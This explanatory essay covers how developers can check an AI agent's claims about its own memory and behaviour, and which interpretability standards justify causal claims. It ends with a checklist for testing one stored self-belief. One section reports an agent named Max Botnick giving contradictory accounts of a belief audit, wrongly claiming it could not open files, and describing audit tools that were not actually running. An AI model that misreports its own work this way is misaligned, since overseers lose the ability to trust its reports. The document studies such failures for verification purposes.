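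Even if concept injection does show introspection, the reports it tests differ from those a developer would want. "I am unsure about this date" describes an ordinary state that arises from the task, whereas these experiments used artificial states that researchers had imposed. A model might detect one kind of state and not the other.

### An agent that audited its own beliefs

Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes how a researcher asked an agent named Max Botnick to audit its stored beliefs about itself. The agent, which uses a design called OmegaClaw, combines language models with a symbolic memory and talks with SingularityNET staff on their chat server. It reported that it had recorded seven beliefs as honestly as it could, and that it discovered five were inflated only when a colleague named Kevin challenged them.

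Later in the same conversation, the agent said that it had caught none of the seven inflated beliefs and that Kevin had caught two. Its two accounts differ on whether five or all seven beliefs were inflated, and on whether Kevin caught five or two. Goertzel doesn't remark on the difference. The agent used the later count to estimate a quantity in a theorem about honesty, $2/7 \approx 0.286$, and Goertzel took this as a sign that it was connecting the mathematics to its own experience. Without the audit records, nobody can tell whether either account is right.

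The agent gave another unreliable report in the same exchange. It said it could not open files on Google Drive, then opened one after Goertzel questioned this. Anyone could check that claim within minutes, whereas its claims about past audits were more impressive and harder to check.

The agent nevertheless made a good proposal, which was to run audits on a schedule instead of waiting for it to notice an inconsistency, because an agent can't respond to a contradiction it doesn't detect. When Goertzel asked a few days later whether it could make such changes, it said it had built the audit tools but they were not yet running in its continuous loop. If that report was accurate, the mechanism existed but did nothing. The weekly consolidation in the chatbot Lita was similar. Lita described itself as changing through its conversations, but nothing in its write log supported this.

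### What a report adds to the logs and the store

A developer with access to the logs and the store already has better evidence for most of what an agent can say about itself.

| The agent's report | Better evidence | What the report can still add |
|---|---|---|
| "I once got a deadline wrong" | The log of that session | A suggestion of where in the log to look |
| "My notes say I double-check dates" | The store | A sign that the entry reached the prompt |
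| "I will check the next date" | The agent's behaviour on the next date | A quick prediction |
| "I checked because I once got a deadline wrong" | Rerunning the task without the entry | A hypothesis about the cause |
| "I am unsure about this date" | None in the logs or the store, unless they include activations | Possibly new information about an internal state |

Repeating a report, like repeating an entry in weekly summaries, doesn't strengthen the evidence. Suppose the deadline entry is in the prompt, the agent tells a user that it double-checks dates, and the software saves this statement as a new observation. Under a rule like Lita's, four such conversations would settle the entry, even though every statement came from it. A system that stores an agent's statements about itself should therefore record which entries were in the prompt when the agent made them.

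Developers can test whether the agent's reports add anything to the written evidence by comparing its predictions with another model's. They could give the other model the same logs, store and task, and ask both models whether the agent will check the date. If the other model predicts equally well, the agent's report has added nothing. The other model should be at least as capable as the agent, since a weaker one might do worse simply because it is worse at making predictions. Even if the agent predicts clearly better, its advantage might come from habits or facts learned in training rather than from observing its current state.

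Reports of doubt are the most promising case, because the store and ordinary logs contain no record of the state they describe. A developer could ask the agent how sure it is of each date and later compare its answers with the correct dates. If it reports doubt much more often when it is wrong, the reports can help decide which dates a person should check, whether or not they involve introspection. To test whether the reports depend on an internal state, the developer would have to alter the activations that seem to represent doubt and see whether the reports change. A natural language autoencoder like those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could help find those activations, but it could not replace the test.

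## When an interpretation counts as verified

Suppose a developer alters the activations that seem to represent doubt, and the agent's reports of doubt change. The claim that these activations represent doubt and produce the reports is an interpretation. So is the claim that the deadline entry makes the agent check dates. Researchers have proposed several standards for when experimental results justify an interpretation. Most come from research on the internals of neural networks, but they can be adapted to a store of self-knowledge.

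### Necessity and sufficiency

A part of a system is necessary for a behaviour if removing the part weakens the behaviour, and sufficient if the part can produce the behaviour without the others. Barez and colleagues give a score for each:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without the part}}}{M_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only the part}}}{M_{\text{normal}}},$$

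where $M$ measures the behaviour, such as the share of dates an agent checks. Suppose the agent normally checks 90% of dates. It checks 60% when the developer deletes the deadline entry, and 63% when the developer deletes every other entry instead. The entry's necessity is $1 - 0.60/0.90 = 0.33$ and its sufficiency is $0.63/0.90 = 0.70$.

If the agent checks 60% of dates even with an empty store, most of a sufficiency score of 0.70 comes from the network. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each score with the score for randomly chosen parts of the same size. They also recommend measuring specificity, or how far the effect is limited to the behaviour in question. If deleting the deadline entry also makes the agent stop checking names and sums, the entry may be making the agent careful in general.

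Few interpretations of networks do well on every criterion. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

A necessity test can also miss a real cause. Suppose the deadline entry and a habit from training are each enough to make the agent check a date. Removing either one changes nothing, and the checks stop only if the developer removes both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks, where other parts often compensate when researchers disable one. A necessity of zero therefore shows that the agent can check dates without the entry, but not that the entry has no effect.

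### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set a stricter standard. They treat the network and the description of it as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing one from another. The description is faithful if intervening on the network and intervening on the description give matching results:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(I)}).$$

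Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the network, $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the description, $I$ is an intervention on the network, and $\omega(I)$ is the corresponding intervention on the description. The function $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all variables after an intervention, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the description's. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart in the description.

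A tiny network from the same paper can serve as an example. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a message contains a date and $x_2$ be 1 if the prompt contains the deadline entry. Each is otherwise 0. The description has two variables, $A_1 = x_1$ and $A_2 = x_2$, and predicts a check when both are 1. The network has two internal units that mix the inputs (all numbers are rounded):

$$y_1 = 0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

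It checks the date when $1.28y_1 + 0.60y_2 = 2$. This sum always equals $x_1 + x_2$, so the network does what the description predicts. Neither unit stands for the date or the entry, but two combinations of them do:

$$A_1 = 0.94y_1 - 0.34y_2, \qquad A_2 = 0.34y_1 + 0.94y_2.$$

A developer can test this translation in three steps:

1. Run the network on a message that contains a date, without the entry in the prompt. The units are $(0.94, -0.34)$, which translates to $A_1 = 1$ and $A_2 = 0$, and there is no check.
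2. Set $A_2$ to 1 in the description, as if the entry had been in the prompt. The description now predicts a check.
3. Make the same change in the network. Translating $(1, 1)$ back gives units of $(1.28, 0.60)$, the sum comes to 2, and the network checks the date.

The results match. Suppose another developer decides that $y_2$ alone represents the entry, because $x_2$ has the larger weight in it. When the prompt contains the entry and the message has no date, $y_2$ is 0.94. Copying that value into the first run gives units of $(0.94, 0.94)$ and a sum of 1.77, so the network doesn't check the date, although the description says it should. This one mismatch refutes the translation. The description predicts the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly, so watching that behaviour would never have revealed the error.

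Large networks seldom match a simple description exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy. They copy values from one run into another and measure how often the network and the description then give the same output.

### When a perfect match means nothing

The result of this test depends on which translations the researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They also tested language models with random weights on a standard task, in which a model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave something to someone, and has to supply the name "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough translation they reached 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm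 that can.

Allowing only linear translations, such as the weighted sums in the example, prevents this. But networks may store some information non-linearly, and a linear translation would miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two risks. They found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as a model was trained. Researchers should therefore report how complicated their translation is along with its accuracy.

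*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests repeating an analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only what the trained network shows beyond that. The paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar result in which a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could predict to some extent whether film reviews were positive.

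Developers could adapt this control to a self-knowledge graph by running the whole checking procedure on another agent's graph, using the original agent's logs and decisions. If the procedure finds as much support for the other agent's entries as for the original agent's own, it can't confirm the original agent's entries.

### Statistical guarantees for interventional tests

All these tests produce averages over a limited number of runs. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for such an average is valid only if developers fix the number of runs in advance. Developers often watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes the interval unreliable because each extra look is another chance to be misled by luck.

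Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a method that allows for this. The developer first declares the quantity to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[Y(X, I)],$$

where $X$ is an input drawn from a declared distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a declared distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score from 0 to 1. The score could be 1 when the network and the description agree and 0 when they don't. After each run $n$, the method gives an interval $C_n$, with the guarantee

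$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \geq 1) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, so the developer can look after every run and stop at any time. In the simplest version, $C_n$ extends on either side of the average score by

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

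After 2,000 runs, $b_n$ is about 0.07. It would be about 0.03 if the developer had fixed the number of runs in advance, so letting the developer check results along the way roughly doubles the width. A more elaborate version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, it typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs to certify a result.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

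- The score has fixed upper and lower limits.
- The inputs are independent draws from the declared distribution.
- The developer can concentrate on likely failures, but has to choose the rule for sampling each intervention before seeing its score, and then reweight the results to match $\Pi$.
- The developer chose the quantity in advance. Someone who tests 1,000 entries and reports the most influential one has to correct for the selection, for example by dividing $\delta$ by 1,000.

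The verdict can also depend heavily on which interventions the developer declares. Asiaee simplified an image classifier by removing half of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped the values of the remaining units between images in both the original and the simplified network. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and the method certified agreement of at least 90% after 64 runs. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. Similarly, certifying that the deadline entry affects how the system handles routine emails would not certify that it affects how the system handles contracts.

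A certified score doesn't identify a single mechanism either. Asiaee tested five circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on the task with Mary and John. The method certified that each restored at least 95% of the behaviour, so the scores don't show which heads make up the mechanism. Asiaee says the method deals with estimation and leaves open whether an interpretation captures the right causal structure.

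### Why validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often confuse these two problems. A validation score measures what changed when researchers intervened. Identification is the argument that this change supports one mechanism over its rivals. It rests on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the causal claim to follow from the result.

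Suppose that deleting the deadline entry lowers the rate of date checks from 90% to 60%. To conclude that the agent uses what the entry says, the developer has to assume at least three things:

- The deletion changed nothing else that matters, such as the order of the other entries.
- The deletion didn't trigger some other process that suppresses checks.
- What the log counts as a check is a real one, in which the agent opens the source document and doesn't just write that it has checked.

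The drop of 30 percentage points is the same whether or not these assumptions hold, so a larger drop or more runs can't confirm them.

Lin and Liu propose that every paper on the inner workings of networks should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the kind of argument that supports it.
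3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse what happens if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

This follows the practice in econometrics, where papers on causal effects are expected to state their assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. The fourth item best guards against this because it requires authors to say how they could be wrong.

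Lin and Liu also audited 10 hand-picked published papers, with one coder searching the main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three more did so in part.

In a larger audit with two coders, 0 of 30 papers had such a section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year. Abstracts rarely mention what sections a paper contains, so this result is weak evidence about the papers. When the coders judged how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed on only 57% of the papers (kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how they resolved disagreements. Their main argument doesn't depend on these counts, since a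 causal conclusion needs its assumptions however many papers leave them out.

### A patch that works through an unused route

Researchers often search for a direction in activation space that represents a concept, then patch it by replacing the part of the activation along that direction with its value from another run. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the model uses that direction. The assumption behind this conclusion has caused a long dispute, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the conclusion can be wrong.

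Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three internal units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also contains the input but does not affect the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0.

Running the network on 1 gives $h = (1, 0, 1)$. Patching in the value from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes this to $h = (3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The output would also be 5 if the patched direction carried the input, but in normal runs that direction contributes nothing to the output. The patch moved part of the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs into $h_2$, which is normally inactive.

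Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They searched one layer for a direction that represents which name comes first. Patching that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output reduced the effect to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, which makes that direction a much better candidate for what the model uses.

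Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling such results illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They show that the test of removing the inert part also rejects $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. With the inert part removed, patching from 5 into 1 along $h_3$ gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that patching the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues favor measuring how much the model's preference changes, because several parts of a network may each contribute a little to an answer.

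The reply shows that the test isn't reliable by itself. But it doesn't explain why patching one direction had a large effect when patching the whole layer had almost none. If the model normally relied on that layer for the order of the names, patching the whole layer should have had more effect, unless two parts of the layer normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to be common.

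Suppose a developer finds that patching a direction makes the agent check dates, and labels that direction "memory of the missed deadline". The patch shows that the direction can trigger a check. The developer also needs to patch the whole layer, and to test whether the direction's value differs between ordinary runs in which the agent checks dates and runs in which it doesn't.

### Feature dictionaries that disagree

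Another common method, the sparse autoencoder, assumes that a network's activations have one correct set of building blocks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers then name the features, using labels such as "deadlines" or "caution". If these features are the units the network computes with, another dictionary learned from the same network should contain mostly the same ones.

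Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. Some of this gap is expected, since a larger autoencoder has room for more features. But many of the larger one's features could also be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's features, so there is no good reason to think either autoencoder contains the model's basic units.

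A feature called "careful with dates" might appear in one dictionary, be split into "careful" and "dates" in another, and be absent from a third. Strengthening it might still make the agent check more dates. That would show that the direction has an effect, but not that the network has a separate trait corresponding to a node in the graph. Before treating a feature as part of a self-model, a developer should at least train several dictionaries and check whether the feature appears in most of them.

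### Whether prediction and repair are enough

Some researchers think looking for the one true mechanism is unrealistic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as simplified models that are valuable because they help people predict and control a system. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) require interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and see repairing faults as one of their main uses.

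A falsifiable claim has to specify what would count against it. "The agent is careful with dates" is too vague to test, but "The agent will open the source document for at least nine of the next ten dates" would be false if the agent failed to open it for two of them. Whether an explanation helps people repair errors is just as easy to measure. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's debugging utility as how much more likely people are to fix an error with the explanation than without it.

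Lee and colleagues cite a model that predicts medical concepts from knee X-rays and then uses them to make its assessment. The assessments improved significantly when experts corrected the concepts. In another case, engineers strengthened a model's features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and the model did better on programming tasks that needed such patterns.

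There is a good argument for accepting this weaker standard. If a behaviour has several causes that are each sufficient, there may be no single real cause. A developer who wants fewer wrong dates can measure whether their number falls without identifying one.

An edit to a model can work even when the interpretation behind it is wrong. Researchers can change what a model says about a fact, such as the location of a landmark, by editing the weights of a layer. Earlier work found that this succeeds even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues explain that such an edit can work by activating a dormant route, much like the patch in their small network.

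Predictions can also succeed for the wrong reason. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose the Spanish masculine "el" might respond to doctors or to men, and researchers can't tell which from the training text. A similar problem has occurred in real models. Researchers studying activations from chat conversations found a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

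The deadline entry illustrates how the two standards differ. Whether the entry or a habit from training causes the checks, the prediction is the same for every date, as long as the entry stays in the prompt and the model stays the same. Suppose the company then switches to a new model that has the same store but lacks the habit. The checks should continue if the entry caused them and stop if the habit did. A developer who had met only the weaker standard would not know which to expect, but one who had tried deleting the entry would have a fairly good idea.

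The weaker standard is therefore enough for routine decisions in familiar conditions, such as which dates a person should review, but not for causal claims or for predicting the effects of an untried change. It also can't confirm the agent's past, since a false memory of a missed deadline might predict date checks as well as a true one. In practice the standards are closer than they sound, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still calls for randomised controls, measures of uncertainty and a check on whether rival explanations fit equally well.

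### A checklist for the deadline entry

The deadline entry makes several claims, and developers usually add others, such as that the entry affects decisions. Each claim needs its own test. The checklist below combines proposals from research on agent memory, auditing and the inner workings of neural networks. None of these works proposes the combination, and it is untested as a whole. As in the Lita audit, each claim can be judged supported, contradicted or unresolved.

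| Link and claim | Test | Result that would refute the claim | When to answer "unresolved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| History to entry: the agent got a deadline wrong | Compare the entry with the earlier log, as in DerivAudit, and with outside records such as the calendar | The agent correctly repeated a date that a user had got wrong | The session is missing from the log |
| History to entry: the agent double-checks dates | Count the dates it checked and those it didn't | It checked fewer dates than a threshold set in advance | The log records only the checks |
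| History to entry: the error led to the habit | Restore the agent to its state before the error, then replay later events with and without it | The habit develops equally often without the error | No copy of the earlier state exists |
| Consolidation: new evidence can change the entry | Add a repetition and a contradiction to a copy of the store | The entry and its confidence stay the same | Human judges can't agree on what counts as a repetition |
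| Retrieval: the entry reaches the prompt when the agent handles a date | Inspect the full prompts for a sample of date tasks | The entry is missing from most of them | The software doesn't save prompts |
| Decision: the entry makes the agent check | Delete, reverse and reword the entry, as well as changing single relationships as in ReplayLens | The effect of the entry's content is smaller than a minimum set in advance | The interval includes values on both sides of that minimum |
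| Internal state: a representation of possible error carries the entry's effect | Swap the representation, and compare with random directions, the whole layer and a randomised network | Swapping it has no more effect than swapping a random direction | Several incompatible interpretations pass |
| Report: the agent says it checked because of the entry | Compare the report with the result of the decision test | The agent gives this reason in cases where it checks just as often without the entry | The decision test is unresolved |

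Developers have to set the minimum effect before they run the decision test. Suppose they choose 5 percentage points and run the agent on 500 tasks, once with the entry and once without. The agent checks 90% of dates with the entry and 78% without, a difference of 12 points. Because a difference between two runs can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, Asiaee's simplest interval is twice as wide as before. It runs from about −14 to 38 points, so the result is "unresolved". The same difference after 20,000 pairs of runs would give an interval from about 7 to 17 points, which would support the claim. The more elaborate method would probably need far fewer pairs. In one of Asiaee's comparisons of two simplified networks, it reduced the uncertainty from ±6.7 points to ±1.6.

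If deleting the entry has no effect on the agent's checks, the developer can reject the claim that they currently depend on it. The entry might still be able to trigger checks by itself, because a trained habit may be causing them after the entry is deleted. To find out, the developer has to weaken the habit, for instance by altering the activations that drive it, and then test the entry again. If nobody knows how to weaken the habit, the question stays unresolved.

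Every "unresolved" verdict should include a note on what evidence would settle the question. Verifying other links in the chain doesn't settle it, because each link can fail while the others hold.

Different claims in one entry can get different verdicts. Suppose the log shows that the agent got a deadline wrong and has since checked 180 of 200 dates. The entry was in nearly all the prompts, but deleting it makes no measurable difference to the checks, and no copy of the agent from before the error exists. The developer can record the error and the habit as supported, the entry's current influence on the checks as contradicted, and whether the error caused the habit as unresolved.
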